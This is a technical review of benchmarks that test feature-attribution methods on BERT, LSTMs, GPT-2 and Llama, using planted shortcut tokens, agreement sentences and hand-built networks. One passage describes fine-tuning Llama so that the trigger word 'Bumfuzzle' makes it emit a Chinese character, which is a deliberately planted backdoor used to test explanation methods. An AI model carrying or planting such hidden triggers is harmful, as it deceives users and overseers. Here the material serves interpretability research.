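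BERT passed both. Its accuracy with the mixed data was at least 99.7% for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, while the models trained on the original data got 50%. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

Finally, each attribution method ranks the tokens, and two measures compare the ranking with the shortcut. Precision at k is the share of the k shortcut tokens that appear in the top k places, where k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked shortcut token. If a method puts the tokens of an ordered pair in places 1 and 14, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 14.

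### The best method for BERT

Each cell below lists BERT's precision for the single token, then the token in context, then the ordered pair. Here, integrated gradients (IG) explains the logit using 100 steps, and LIME uses 3,000 masked copies of each text.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
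| IG, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |

The gradient norm, the simplest of these methods, almost always found the planted tokens. LIME did about as well with a single token but worse with two. For the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, a reader had to go 2 places down the gradient norm's ranking to find both tokens, compared with 97 places for LIME and 214 for Gradient×Input.

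LIME's results also depended on its settings. Masking with the unknown-word token usually worked better than masking with BERT's own mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT saw the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. This explanation fits the validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which requires the model's training to cover the altered inputs.

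The ranking of the methods largely reversed on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network like those in the early attention studies.

| Method, LSTM | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |

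With two tokens, the gradient norm's precision was close to 0.5, the score for finding one token and missing the other. Gradient×Input had perfect precision on the single token but only 0.35 on IMDB's token in context, so a method that finds an easy shortcut may miss a harder one. Bastings and colleagues suggest that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy than the LSTM's, but they do not test this. They also trained each model only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

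The sign of the scores may explain some of the failures. The protocol uses signed scores to rank tokens by how strongly they support the prediction. If a method gives one token of an ordered pair a large negative score, that token ranks at the bottom even though the method detected it. The gradient norm avoids this problem because it is never negative. Sign does not explain Gradient×Input's score of 0.29 for a single token on SST2, since that token alone determines the label and must support it.

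### Why IG matched Gradient×Input

On BERT, IG with a zero baseline had the same precision as Gradient×Input in all nine cases. It made no difference whether IG used 100 or 1,000 steps, or whether it explained the logit or the probability. On the LSTM, the two methods differed, and switching IG from the logit to the probability changed its results.

BERT applies LayerNorm to its embeddings before the first attention block, which could explain the match. This explanation is an inference, since Bastings and colleagues report the match but not its cause.

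Suppose IG shrinks the whole vector x entering this LayerNorm to αx at a fraction α of the path. LayerNorm enlarges even very short vectors to the standard size, so the rest of BERT receives almost the same input at every step.

As derived earlier, LayerNorm leaves each token with a tiny Gradient×Input score, proportional to ε divided by the variance. At αx the variance is α² times as large, so this leftover grows by a factor of about 1/α². IG multiplies the gradient by x instead of αx, which adds another factor of 1/α. With m steps,

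IG of token i ≈ (1/m) Σₖ (m/k)³ · Gradient×Input of token i ≈ 1.2m² · Gradient×Input of token i

The factor is about 12,000 for 100 steps and 1.2 million for 1,000. It is the same for every token, so it does not change the ranking. Explaining the probability multiplies all the scores by another shared factor, because the probability barely changes along the path. This account therefore predicts all three observations for BERT. It does not apply to the LSTM, which has no LayerNorm there.

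LayerNorm would also explain why another score, the average of the gradient's entries, failed. Adding the same amount to every entry of a vector does not change LayerNorm's output, so the gradient's entries must sum to zero. This score's precision on BERT was between 0.34 and 0.46 and differed slightly between logits and probabilities. The differences probably come from rounding, because an exact calculation would give zero for every token in both cases.

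Rounding is also the weak point of the explanation, because scores as small as the remainders left by ε should be sensitive to it, yet the mean ranks of Gradient×Input and zero-baseline IG differed by at most one place. The explanation also requires x to include the position vector, because shrinking only the word embedding would change its proportion to the position vector in LayerNorm's input. A direct test would hold LayerNorm's divisor constant and check whether the two methods still match.

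The original reason for the zero baseline does not apply to BERT, because LayerNorm removes differences in embedding length. Sundararajan and colleagues chose this baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents no importance.

They also advise choosing a baseline for which the model's output is near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that for a sequence of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding tokens. This agrees with most of Bastings and colleagues' tests, in which the mask baseline did better. For a single token, however, both outputs were about 1.4, so mask tokens are not neutral at every length.

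### Making other evidence useless

A model can ignore a feature planted in its training data. If every image of a bird has a sky background, a classifier can learn the bird, the sky or both. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked an earlier benchmark with dogs and birds on different backgrounds. The benchmark assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background, but a model trained on it could classify well from the animal alone.

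To fix this, they change the labels before inserting the feature. With two classes, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so a model with 97% accuracy must be using the inserted feature.

A model can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. For example, if only positive images have a watermark, a model can recognise a negative image by its lack of one. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere an insertion could have changed the input, whether or not the input contains one.

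#### Images

Their image model was ResNet-34, a convolutional network rather than a Transformer. The researchers trained it to classify photographs of similar bird species, but they assigned the labels at random and altered the photographs in one class by blurring them, changing their colour or brightness, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. They then tested five methods on the models with over 95% accuracy. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, placing 69% of its attribution in the altered regions. Those regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that spread attribution evenly would have scored 40%. The researchers expected nearly 100%.

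For some of these alterations, 100% may be too strict. Comparing the middle of a photograph with its edges helps show whether someone has brightened the middle. The edges alone do not predict the random label, but they help interpret the middle, just as the noise measurement helped interpret the blood test. A model could therefore reach high accuracy while using pixels outside the altered region.

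#### Attention and rationales

In a cleaner experiment on text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Any one article is enough to predict the label, and no other word helps. Their classifier was a BiLSTM with one attention layer, similar to the models in the 2019 dispute over attention.

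The model's accuracy was over 97%, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely above their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average. In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and all the articles in the second half were the same randomly chosen word. The useful articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run, they had received almost all of the attention, but retraining did not reliably reproduce this.

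The test shows that a heatmap of the words would mislead a reader, but the attention layer may still have selected useful vectors, since the BiLSTM could have copied the articles' information to other positions. The 8.6% figure also does not apply directly to Transformers.

Rationale models, in which one part selects words and another classifies the text using only those words, did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested two designs, both originally built on recurrent networks. One trains its selector by reinforcement learning, and the other replaces the yes-or-no choice of each word with a continuous approximation. When allowed to select between 7% and 15% of the words, both designs found the articles almost perfectly, except for the continuous version at the lowest rate, which often chose the first few words of a review.

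They did worse when half the articles carried no information. The selected words were almost all articles, but the model trained by reinforcement learning in particular missed some useful ones and chose useless ones instead. By design, the classifier sees only the selected words, but it may not use all of them.

### A trigger word in a language model

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a model that generates text to respond to a trigger word. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on ordinary prompts paired with the model's usual answers, and on the same prompts with the word "Bumfuzzle" added, paired with a single Chinese character. If the fine-tuned model gives that character, an explanation should attribute it to the trigger word.

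They trained two versions. The first kept its general ability, solving 50.8% of a set of school maths problems compared with 49.8% for the original model. The second, which they optimised harder to respond to the trigger, solved 8.0%. The table gives the trigger's score relative to the positive attribution in the prompt, where 1 is ideal.

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
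| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP, a faster Shapley estimate | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Leave-one-out suits this test because the prompt contains one trigger and no substitute for it. Lee and colleagues attribute IG's failure to its straight path, which passes through embeddings that correspond to no real token. They used a white-space token as the baseline, so a zero-vector baseline did not cause the failure. The comparison does not include the gradient norm, the best method for BERT, so we don't know whether it would also find the trigger in Llama.

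The same benchmark has an image test that compares a convolutional network with a small vision Transformer. When the backgrounds gave no information about the class, IG placed 95% of its attribution on the correct shape for the convolutional network but only 68% for the Transformer. The Transformer was also less accurate, at 82% compared with 86%. IG may be worse at explaining Transformers, or this Transformer may have used the background more. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because a model can respond to a background even when it is uninformative.

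*XAI-Units* also includes small networks with hand-set weights. In one, several inputs add the same amount to every class's logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. Yet DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, gave these inputs large scores when run with the popular software library Captum. This happened because Captum applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, while the original method applies it to the logits. Applying the step to the logits reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

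### When there is no signal

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reversed the planting experiment by giving the models nothing to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on random 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another "table", "the" and full stops, and a third 18 different punctuation marks. As expected, the models performed at chance.

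A method with no bias towards particular positions or tokens should rank each position and each type of token first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ten training runs. On BERT, the plain gradient had the strongest position bias of six methods on all three datasets, at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44. IG without multiplication by the input scored 0.15, 0.11 and 0.23. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the datasets but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

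Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two removal measures from *ERASER*, did not detect any of this. Both were close to zero for every method because the models' predictions hardly changed no matter which words were removed.

Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the attribution methods, since the labels contain no pattern. But random labels only ensure that no feature helps on new data. A trained network may still respond more strongly to the first token of an input, because of pretraining or memorised examples, and a faithful method would then rank that token highest. Comparing methods on the same model shows that they tend to rank different tokens highly, but not which method describes the model correctly.

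The bias may also matter less when a model has learned something. In BERT, the gradient norm found the tokens that Bastings and colleagues had planted at random positions, so a strong signal can outweigh position bias. Kamp and colleagues' follow-up is consistent with this. They joined three sentences that each express cause and effect and trained models to recognise such texts. Accuracy was high, and each trio was presented in all six orders, so the most influential sentence should have appeared equally often in each position. BERT's explanations favoured the last sentence only slightly, and where one method was clearly the most biased, it was a version of IG or a Shapley estimate rather than the plain gradient.

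### Do the planted tokens deserve all the credit?

The two checks by Bastings and colleagues show that BERT needs the shortcut to predict the labels in the test. Other words can still affect its output, because most of the training data consists of ordinary reviews, from which BERT also learned to respond to praise and criticism.

Suppose that the model's logit is

f = 8s + w

where s is 1 or −1 depending on the shortcut, and w is the total effect of the other words, between −3 and 3. The shortcut always determines the sign of f, so accuracy is 100% and both checks succeed. Yet the other words can move the logit from 5 to 11. If w is 3, a method that gives them 3 of the 11 points describes the model correctly, and a benchmark that demanded all the credit for the shortcut would mark it down.

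The first version of the Llama model may be a real case. Lee and colleagues report that both versions gave the planted answer in 100% of tests, but leave-one-out scored the trigger 1.000 in one and only 0.078 in the other. Other words may have changed how confident the first version was without changing its answer. Another possible cause is that "Bumfuzzle" consists of several tokens, so the model might still recognise the word with one token missing.

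Zhou and colleagues calculate how much credit an inserted feature deserves when the original features are useful too. They apply Shapley values to accuracy, treating the inserted and the original features as the two players. For a perfect classifier that could also succeed with the inserted feature alone, its share is at least

1.5 − r

When the labels are random (r = 0.5), the inserted feature should get all the credit for the model's accuracy. When 80% of the labels are unchanged, its share can be as low as 70%. These shares are for accuracy over a whole dataset, but a word that never improves accuracy can still change the model's output for a single text.

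Bastings and colleagues use a less strict test, since precision requires only that the shortcut tokens rank highest. In the example above, the shortcut still ranks first as long as no other word has an effect of more than 8. The researchers also repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

Their test has a different gap, because the planted tokens occur nowhere in the original data. A program that ranked unfamiliar tokens first would get a perfect score without using the model. On BERT, the gradient norm might also favor unfamiliar tokens, though to a lesser degree, because LayerNorm gives larger gradients to shorter vectors and newly added tokens might have unusually short ones. One could check this with the texts in which a single special token had no effect on the label, where a good method should rank that token much lower.

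### From planted tokens to natural ones

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a less conspicuous shortcut, actors' names, in IMDB reviews. They trained GPT-2 with one name appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these shortcuts, inserting the "negative" name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. The model relied heavily on the name but also on the rest of the review. At a frequency of 1%, it predicted the sentiment associated with the name almost every time.

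They then scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same gender. A good method should give the planted name a clearly higher score. A method can pass this test without attributing the whole prediction to the name, and a program that looked only for unusual tokens would have little advantage. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than IG did, and so did the researchers' own method, which adds up what selected attention heads copy from each token. However, they designed that method after studying how these same models process the names. They did not test the gradient norm.

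For the gradient norm, the best evidence on natural shortcuts comes from Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They represented each text by its five highest-scoring tokens and used a program to group similar texts. With a two-token shortcut planted in SST2, one group contained all 227 texts with the shortcut and no others, not even texts with only one of the two tokens. This suggests that the gradient norm responds to more than unfamiliarity.

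They applied the same procedure to 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, of which 245 contained a rating such as "4 / 10". In one group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, so a developer who looked at it would discover the shortcut. But the group included only half of the reviews with ratings. Most of the others had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. IG performed poorly on this task, as it had on planted tokens.

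The missing half may not be a failure of the gradient norm, because BERT may not need the rating if a review also calls the film "terrible" and "the worst". Ebert and colleagues conclude that real patterns are subtler than planted ones and do not always determine the label. To find out whether BERT used the rating in a given review, one would have to change the rating and see whether the prediction changed.

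They did run a test of this kind on the toxicity data. They used the gradient norms to choose the ten terms that mattered most on average in toxic comments, then inserted them one at a time into non-toxic comments. This raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for terms chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label. Masking the gradient-norm terms in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, while masking the statistically chosen terms lowered it by 0.22. The gradient norm thus found natural words that strongly influence the model, but averages over many comments do not show that it ranks the words in any one comment correctly.

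Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test an explanation method on a model that is certain to use a known feature before applying it to the model they care about. To investigate "eastwood", a developer could plant another actor's name in a copy of the training data, often enough to change some predictions but not all. If a method fails to find that name, a low score for "eastwood" in the real classifier is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the word.

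## Which methods find the words that grammar says should decide?

Planted tokens look nothing like the evidence in ordinary text, but grammar provides a test with natural words. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, so after "The keys to the cabinet" a language model should prefer "are" to "is". If it does, an explanation should credit "keys". The test is difficult because "cabinet" is singular and closer to the verb. Researchers call such a noun an attractor. *Universal Transformers* (2018) uses this example to describe a set of agreement sentences from Linzen and colleagues (2016), which later became the basis for tests of explanations.

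### "Is" or "are"?

In February 2025, Arras and colleagues published a benchmark of about 29,000 such sentences from Wikipedia. Each has one to four attractors, all of which differ in number from the subject. They used a grammar-parsing program, spaCy, to find the subject of each verb. GPT-2 and Llama receive only the words before the verb, 11 tokens on average. BERT receives the whole sentence with a mask in place of the verb, 30 tokens on average.

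The methods explain a difference between two logits:

D = logit of the preferred verb form − logit of the other form

An explanation of the logit for "are" alone would also credit words that make any verb likely, but a word that raises the logits for "are" and "is" equally has no effect on D. The researchers scored only the sentences in which the model preferred the correct form. The share of such sentences ranged from 92% for GPT-2 small to 97% for BERT-large.

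They used four measures. Suppose D is 2.5 and a method scores "The" at 0.5, "keys" at 1.5, "to" at 2.0, "the" at −0.4 and "cabinet" at −1.1.

| Measure | Definition | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 pointing | 1 if the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the subject's rank, averaged over sentences | 0.5 |
| Relevance mass | The subject's share of all positive scores | 0.375 |
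| Per-token accuracy | Share of tokens with the expected sign: positive for the subject, zero or negative for the rest | 0.6 |

The next table gives top-2 pointing accuracy for all six models. ALTI-Logit does not support BERT.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
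| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The gradient norm found nearly every planted token in BERT. In this test, it ties for first place on BERT-base but is barely better than chance on Llama, so a developer who chose it for its results on BERT would learn almost nothing about which word decided Llama's verb. Gradient×Input is weak throughout. It does clearly better than chance on BERT, but chance is low there because the inputs are longer.

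#### A different winner in each family

AttnLRP is the best method on Llama, but on GPT-2 ALTI-Logit is best and even CP-LRP beats AttnLRP. The pattern holds for both sizes of each model, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one trained network. Arras and colleagues write that they cannot yet explain the difference, because the two architectures share most of their components.

Part of ALTI-Logit's drop on Llama may come from the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In the five Llama examples that the paper prints, ALTI-Logit gives a lot of credit to both this token and the subject, which can push the subject down the ranking. Leaving the token out of the ranking would show how much of the drop it causes.

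The feed-forward blocks could also explain why AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on Llama. Llama's blocks multiply two vectors, and in the earlier deletion tests on Llama 2, AttnLRP's rule for that product accounted for about half of its lead over CP-LRP. But this would not explain why AttnLRP also beats CP-LRP on BERT, whose feed-forward blocks are like GPT-2's.

#### A measure on which most methods fall below chance

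Random scores get 0.5 on per-token accuracy. Gradient×Input, the weakest method on most of the other measures, gets between 0.497 and 0.608. Every other method scores below 0.5 on every model.

An explanation can score well on this measure without finding the subject. Giving every token a negative score would reach an accuracy of about 0.96, because the subject makes up only about 4% of the tokens on average. The gradient norm is never negative, so it has the expected sign only on the subject, and its accuracy on BERT equals the subject's average share of the tokens, 0.041.

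The measure also assumes that no other word supports the correct verb form. Arras and colleagues conclude that this assumption is wrong. LRP's scores must sum to D, apart from the share assigned to biases, and D is positive in every sentence they scored, so small positive scores on several other words do not mean that LRP failed.

### When the labels are wrong

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test when they introduced ALTI-Logit in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues found that this earlier benchmark always marked the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. In "When the guests arrive, the keys to the cabinet are missing", it would mark "guests" as the reason for "are", so a method that correctly ranked "keys"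 first would lose points.

With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on the same model, an increase of 0.21, although the two sets of sentences are not identical. This increase is about twice ALTI-Logit's lead over CP-LRP, the next-best method on GPT-2 small, which scored 0.71.

Labeling errors tend to make good and bad methods look more alike, because a perfect method loses a point for every wrong label, while random scores do about as well whichever word is marked. Here, ALTI-Logit came first on GPT-2 small with both sets of labels.

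The corrected labels may still contain errors, because spaCy makes mistakes and some of the Wikipedia sentences are ungrammatical. Arras and colleagues believe that this does not noticeably affect the comparison between methods. However, in their five printed examples the marked subject comes directly before the verb, so there can be no attractor between them. A parser can produce such a label for "the keys to the cabinet that are missing" by treating "that" as the subject of "are". "That" is the same in the singular and the plural, so the model has to get the number from "keys". If the dataset contains many sentences like this, methods score lower for finding the informative word.

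### Sentences that differ only in gender

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) avoided relying on a parser's labels by rewriting the sentences. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and produced a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. In one dataset they changed every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the other they changed only the words that refer to the subject, so "Aunt" stayed the same. A classifier must identify the version, and an explanation should assign importance to the words that changed.

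They trained different parts of BERT for this task, and also a small model with one attention layer and no pre-training. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sentences.

| Trained parts | All gendered words changed | Only subject words changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Output layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Output layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Output layer and existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
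| Output layer, existing embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small model, trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

The score for an explanation is the share of its total attribution that falls on the changed words. Integrated gradients scored highest on every version of BERT. It had done poorly at finding planted tokens in BERT, but that test ranked tokens by their signed scores. When only the subject's words had changed, most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on those words.

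No method matched a baseline that ignores the model and scores each word by its covariance with the label. The baseline has an advantage because this benchmark defines importance by the data.

#### Bias in the model or error in the method?

Training the embeddings improved the explanations most. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to gender associations in BERT's pre-trained embeddings. For example, BERT may associate "kitchen" with women. The word cannot help in this task because it appears in all three versions of its sentence, but a classifier that keeps those embeddings may still respond to it.

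A faithful explanation of such a classifier would give "kitchen" some credit, which the benchmark would count as an error. A low score can therefore mean that the method is wrong or that the model is biased. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers face the same ambiguity when they use attributions to look for flaws in a model. Replacing "kitchen" with "garden" and checking whether the gender logits change would help separate the two causes.

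The small model, which had no pre-training, seems to support their account. Almost all methods did much better on it, and Gradient×Input came close to the covariance baseline. But this model also has only one attention layer, so its gradients pass through far fewer of the operations that distort them. The result therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from the lack of pre-training.

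The comparison among the BERT models has a similar problem. On the dataset with all gendered words changed, explanations were better when the researchers trained only the embeddings and output layer than when they also trained attention. But they used a learning rate of 0.01 to fine-tune the embeddings without attention and 0.000005 to fine-tune both. The second rate is 2,000 times smaller, so the embeddings trained with attention may hardly have changed from their pre-trained values.

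A classifier with 99.8% accuracy gives different answers to versions of a sentence that differ only in the changed words, so those words together must cause the difference. This does not show that each word matters. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", for example, the classifier might use "She" and ignore "her".

Besides the pronouns and nouns, the verb ending helps to identify the non-binary version, which reads "They touch". Yet the paper's sample record for "Paul loves his dog" marks "Paul" and "his" as important and "loves" as unimportant. If the classifier has to recognise all three versions, an explanation that marks the verb as important could be right.

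### An evidence passage and a distractor

Pramanik and colleagues moved from single words to passages in April 2026, when they tested HETA, their method for language models. HETA's score for token i is

score of i = Mᵢ · (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is a form of attention rollout that accounts for the size of the value vectors. Sᵢ is the curvature score described earlier, and Iᵢ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when a mask replaces the token. None of the three can be negative.

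The test has 2,000 items. Each has a passage from a story summary, then a passage from a science dataset, then a question about the science. For example, a sentence about a woman returning to her village might come before one saying that photosynthesis takes place mainly in leaves, and the question would ask where photosynthesis happens. The methods explain the first token of the model's answer and should assign the credit to the science passage.

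GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the researchers kept only the tokens that both marked. Two human experts checked 200 items. About 93% of the marked tokens were correct, and the marks included about 88% of the tokens the experts considered necessary.

The measure is called Dependent Sentence Attribution, or DSA:

DSA = attribution on the marked evidence − attribution on the story passage

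The researchers first scale each explanation so that its scores sum to 1. The table gives results for some of the methods. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of removing parts of the context, and ReAgent works with any type of model.

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.09 |
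| ReAgent | 3.60 | 3.78 |
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 |

HETA's results are impossible under this definition. HETA has no negative scores, so if its scores sum to 1, its DSA cannot be higher than 1. A method with signed scores could exceed 1, because scores of 3 on the evidence and −2 on the story also sum to 1 but give a DSA of 5. The paper does not explain the scale, and the order of the methods is meaningful only if the same unstated rescaling applies to all of them.

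The order of the passages may also matter, because the story always comes first. In models like these, rollout moves more of the credit towards the beginning of the text with every layer, as it did in the earlier two-token example. This shift could explain its negative result. Putting the science passage first in half of the items would test this.

A more basic problem is that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model probably learned in training where photosynthesis takes place, so it may not need either passage. Changing "leaves" to "roots" in the science passage would help show whether the model used that passage. If the model still answered "leaves", an explanation that attributed the answer entirely to the passage would be wrong, even though it would score very well on this test.

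Pramanik and colleagues also ran a test based on the model's behaviour. They took each method's five highest-scoring tokens and replaced the information passing from them to the answer position with information from another run. In GPT-J, doing this to HETA's tokens lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 0.143, or about a 13% fall in the probability. The log probability fell by 0.081 for attention rollout and 0.067 for gradients. This test is better evidence for HETA than the DSA results because it does not depend on the labels or the unexplained scale.

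HETA's lead was much smaller on an ordinary deletion test with GPT-J. HETA scored 0.60, GiLOT (another recent method) 0.59, and integrated gradients 0.52. HETA masks each token to compute part of its score, so a deletion test should also suit it well.

### Does the model have to use the subject?

The same doubt applies to grammar, where the subject determines which verb is correct but a model could choose that verb using another clue. In "Many people have", "many" is enough to show that the verb should be plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two groups of test sentences for this reason.

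BERT's input also includes the words after the verb, which can give further clues to the verb's form. In "The author of the books [mask] a teacher", the words "a teacher" suggest "is". If BERT relies on them, an explanation that ranks them above "author" is correct, but the agreement benchmark counts it as a failure. Arras and colleagues suggest that scores are lower on BERT because its inputs are longer. Scores could also be lower because BERT uses the later words.

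The models' accuracy of 92% to 97% rules out some alternatives, such as always following the noun nearest the verb, because the attractors would usually mislead a model that did this. However, it does not show that the models used the subject in every sentence.

Ferrando and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL's correct and incorrect predictions. The model was considerably more likely to make a mistake when the words that should decide contributed little to the difference between the logits. This suggests that the model usually needs those words. But they measured the contributions with ALTI-Logit, so the finding is not an independent check of that method.

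A more direct check is to change the subject's number and keep the other words the same. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire". To avoid depending on one verb, it adds up the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of about 1,100 verbs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses similar pairs, with and without a distracting phrase, and *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) changes the subject pronoun in several languages. All three use the pairs to find the parts of a model that handle agreement, but the same pairs could be used to test the scores that explanation methods give to words.

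Suppose a model gives these differences between the logits for "are" and "is":

| Beginning of the sentence | logit("are") − logit("is") |
|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 2.5 |
| The key to the cabinet | −2.1 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 3.1 |

Changing the number of "keys" moves the difference by 4.6 and reverses the model's preference, while changing the number of "cabinet" moves the difference by only 0.6. For this model and this sentence, an explanation of the preference for "are" should therefore rank "keys" above "cabinet". Every version is ordinary English, so the check avoids the unnatural text that removing a word would create ("The to the cabinet").

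A second comparison would remove the whole distracting phrase. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) creates such pairs by deleting the prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, which leaves only "The keys". Comparing the logit differences for the two versions would show how much the whole phrase shifts the model towards the wrong verb.

Changing only the subject can still fail to reveal its role if another word also marks number. If "keys" is changed to "key" in "These keys to the cabinet", the model may continue to prefer "are" because of "These", even if it used "keys" in the original sentence. The researcher would have to change both words together, then each one separately, to find out whether either alone is enough to make the model prefer "are".

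A stricter agreement benchmark could keep only the sentences in which changing the subject's number reverses the model's preference. The selection would differ between models, since the same sentence might pass for GPT-2 and fail for BERT. But each remaining label would be based on the model's behaviour as well as on English grammar.

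## What do models built to a known design show?

If changing a sentence's subject reverses a model's choice of verb, the model uses the subject. The change does not show what else the model uses, or which of its internal parts produce that choice. Some researchers remove this uncertainty by setting the weights themselves, as Lee and colleagues did for the small networks in *XAI-Units*. If an explanation then disagrees with the design, either the explanation method is wrong or the researchers expected the wrong answer.

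### Why designed data is not enough

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that training a network on designed data does not guarantee that it uses the designed features. They trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images without using the objects in the centre.

They therefore built a convolutional network by hand. Each image contains several coloured patches on a plain background, and the network names the colour that covers the most pixels. Its first layers recognise exact colour values. For whole numbers x and i, the combination

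sᵢ(x) = ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so s₄(x) − s₅(x) is 1 only when x is 5. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise one colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the counts become the logits. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally. It counts for its own colour and, after the softmax, against the others.

The researchers compared each explanation with this known answer using an F1 score, which is high only if the attribution falls mostly on relevant pixels and covers most of them. A method failed if it scored below 0.5.

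| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, an estimate of Shapley values | Passed when signs were ignored, failed on positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | Passed with two of three ways of dividing the image into regions |
| Integrated gradients | Failed with a black baseline, passed with the background colour |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out for image regions) | Failed with black, passed with the background colour |
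| GradCAM, IBA and ExPerturb | Passed on positive pixels, compared with a blurred version of the answer |

Part of the improvement from the better baseline is automatic. If the baseline is the background colour, every background pixel matches it and so scores zero, whatever its gradient. A developer who uses this baseline already knows which pixels are irrelevant, and ordinary text has no equivalent token.

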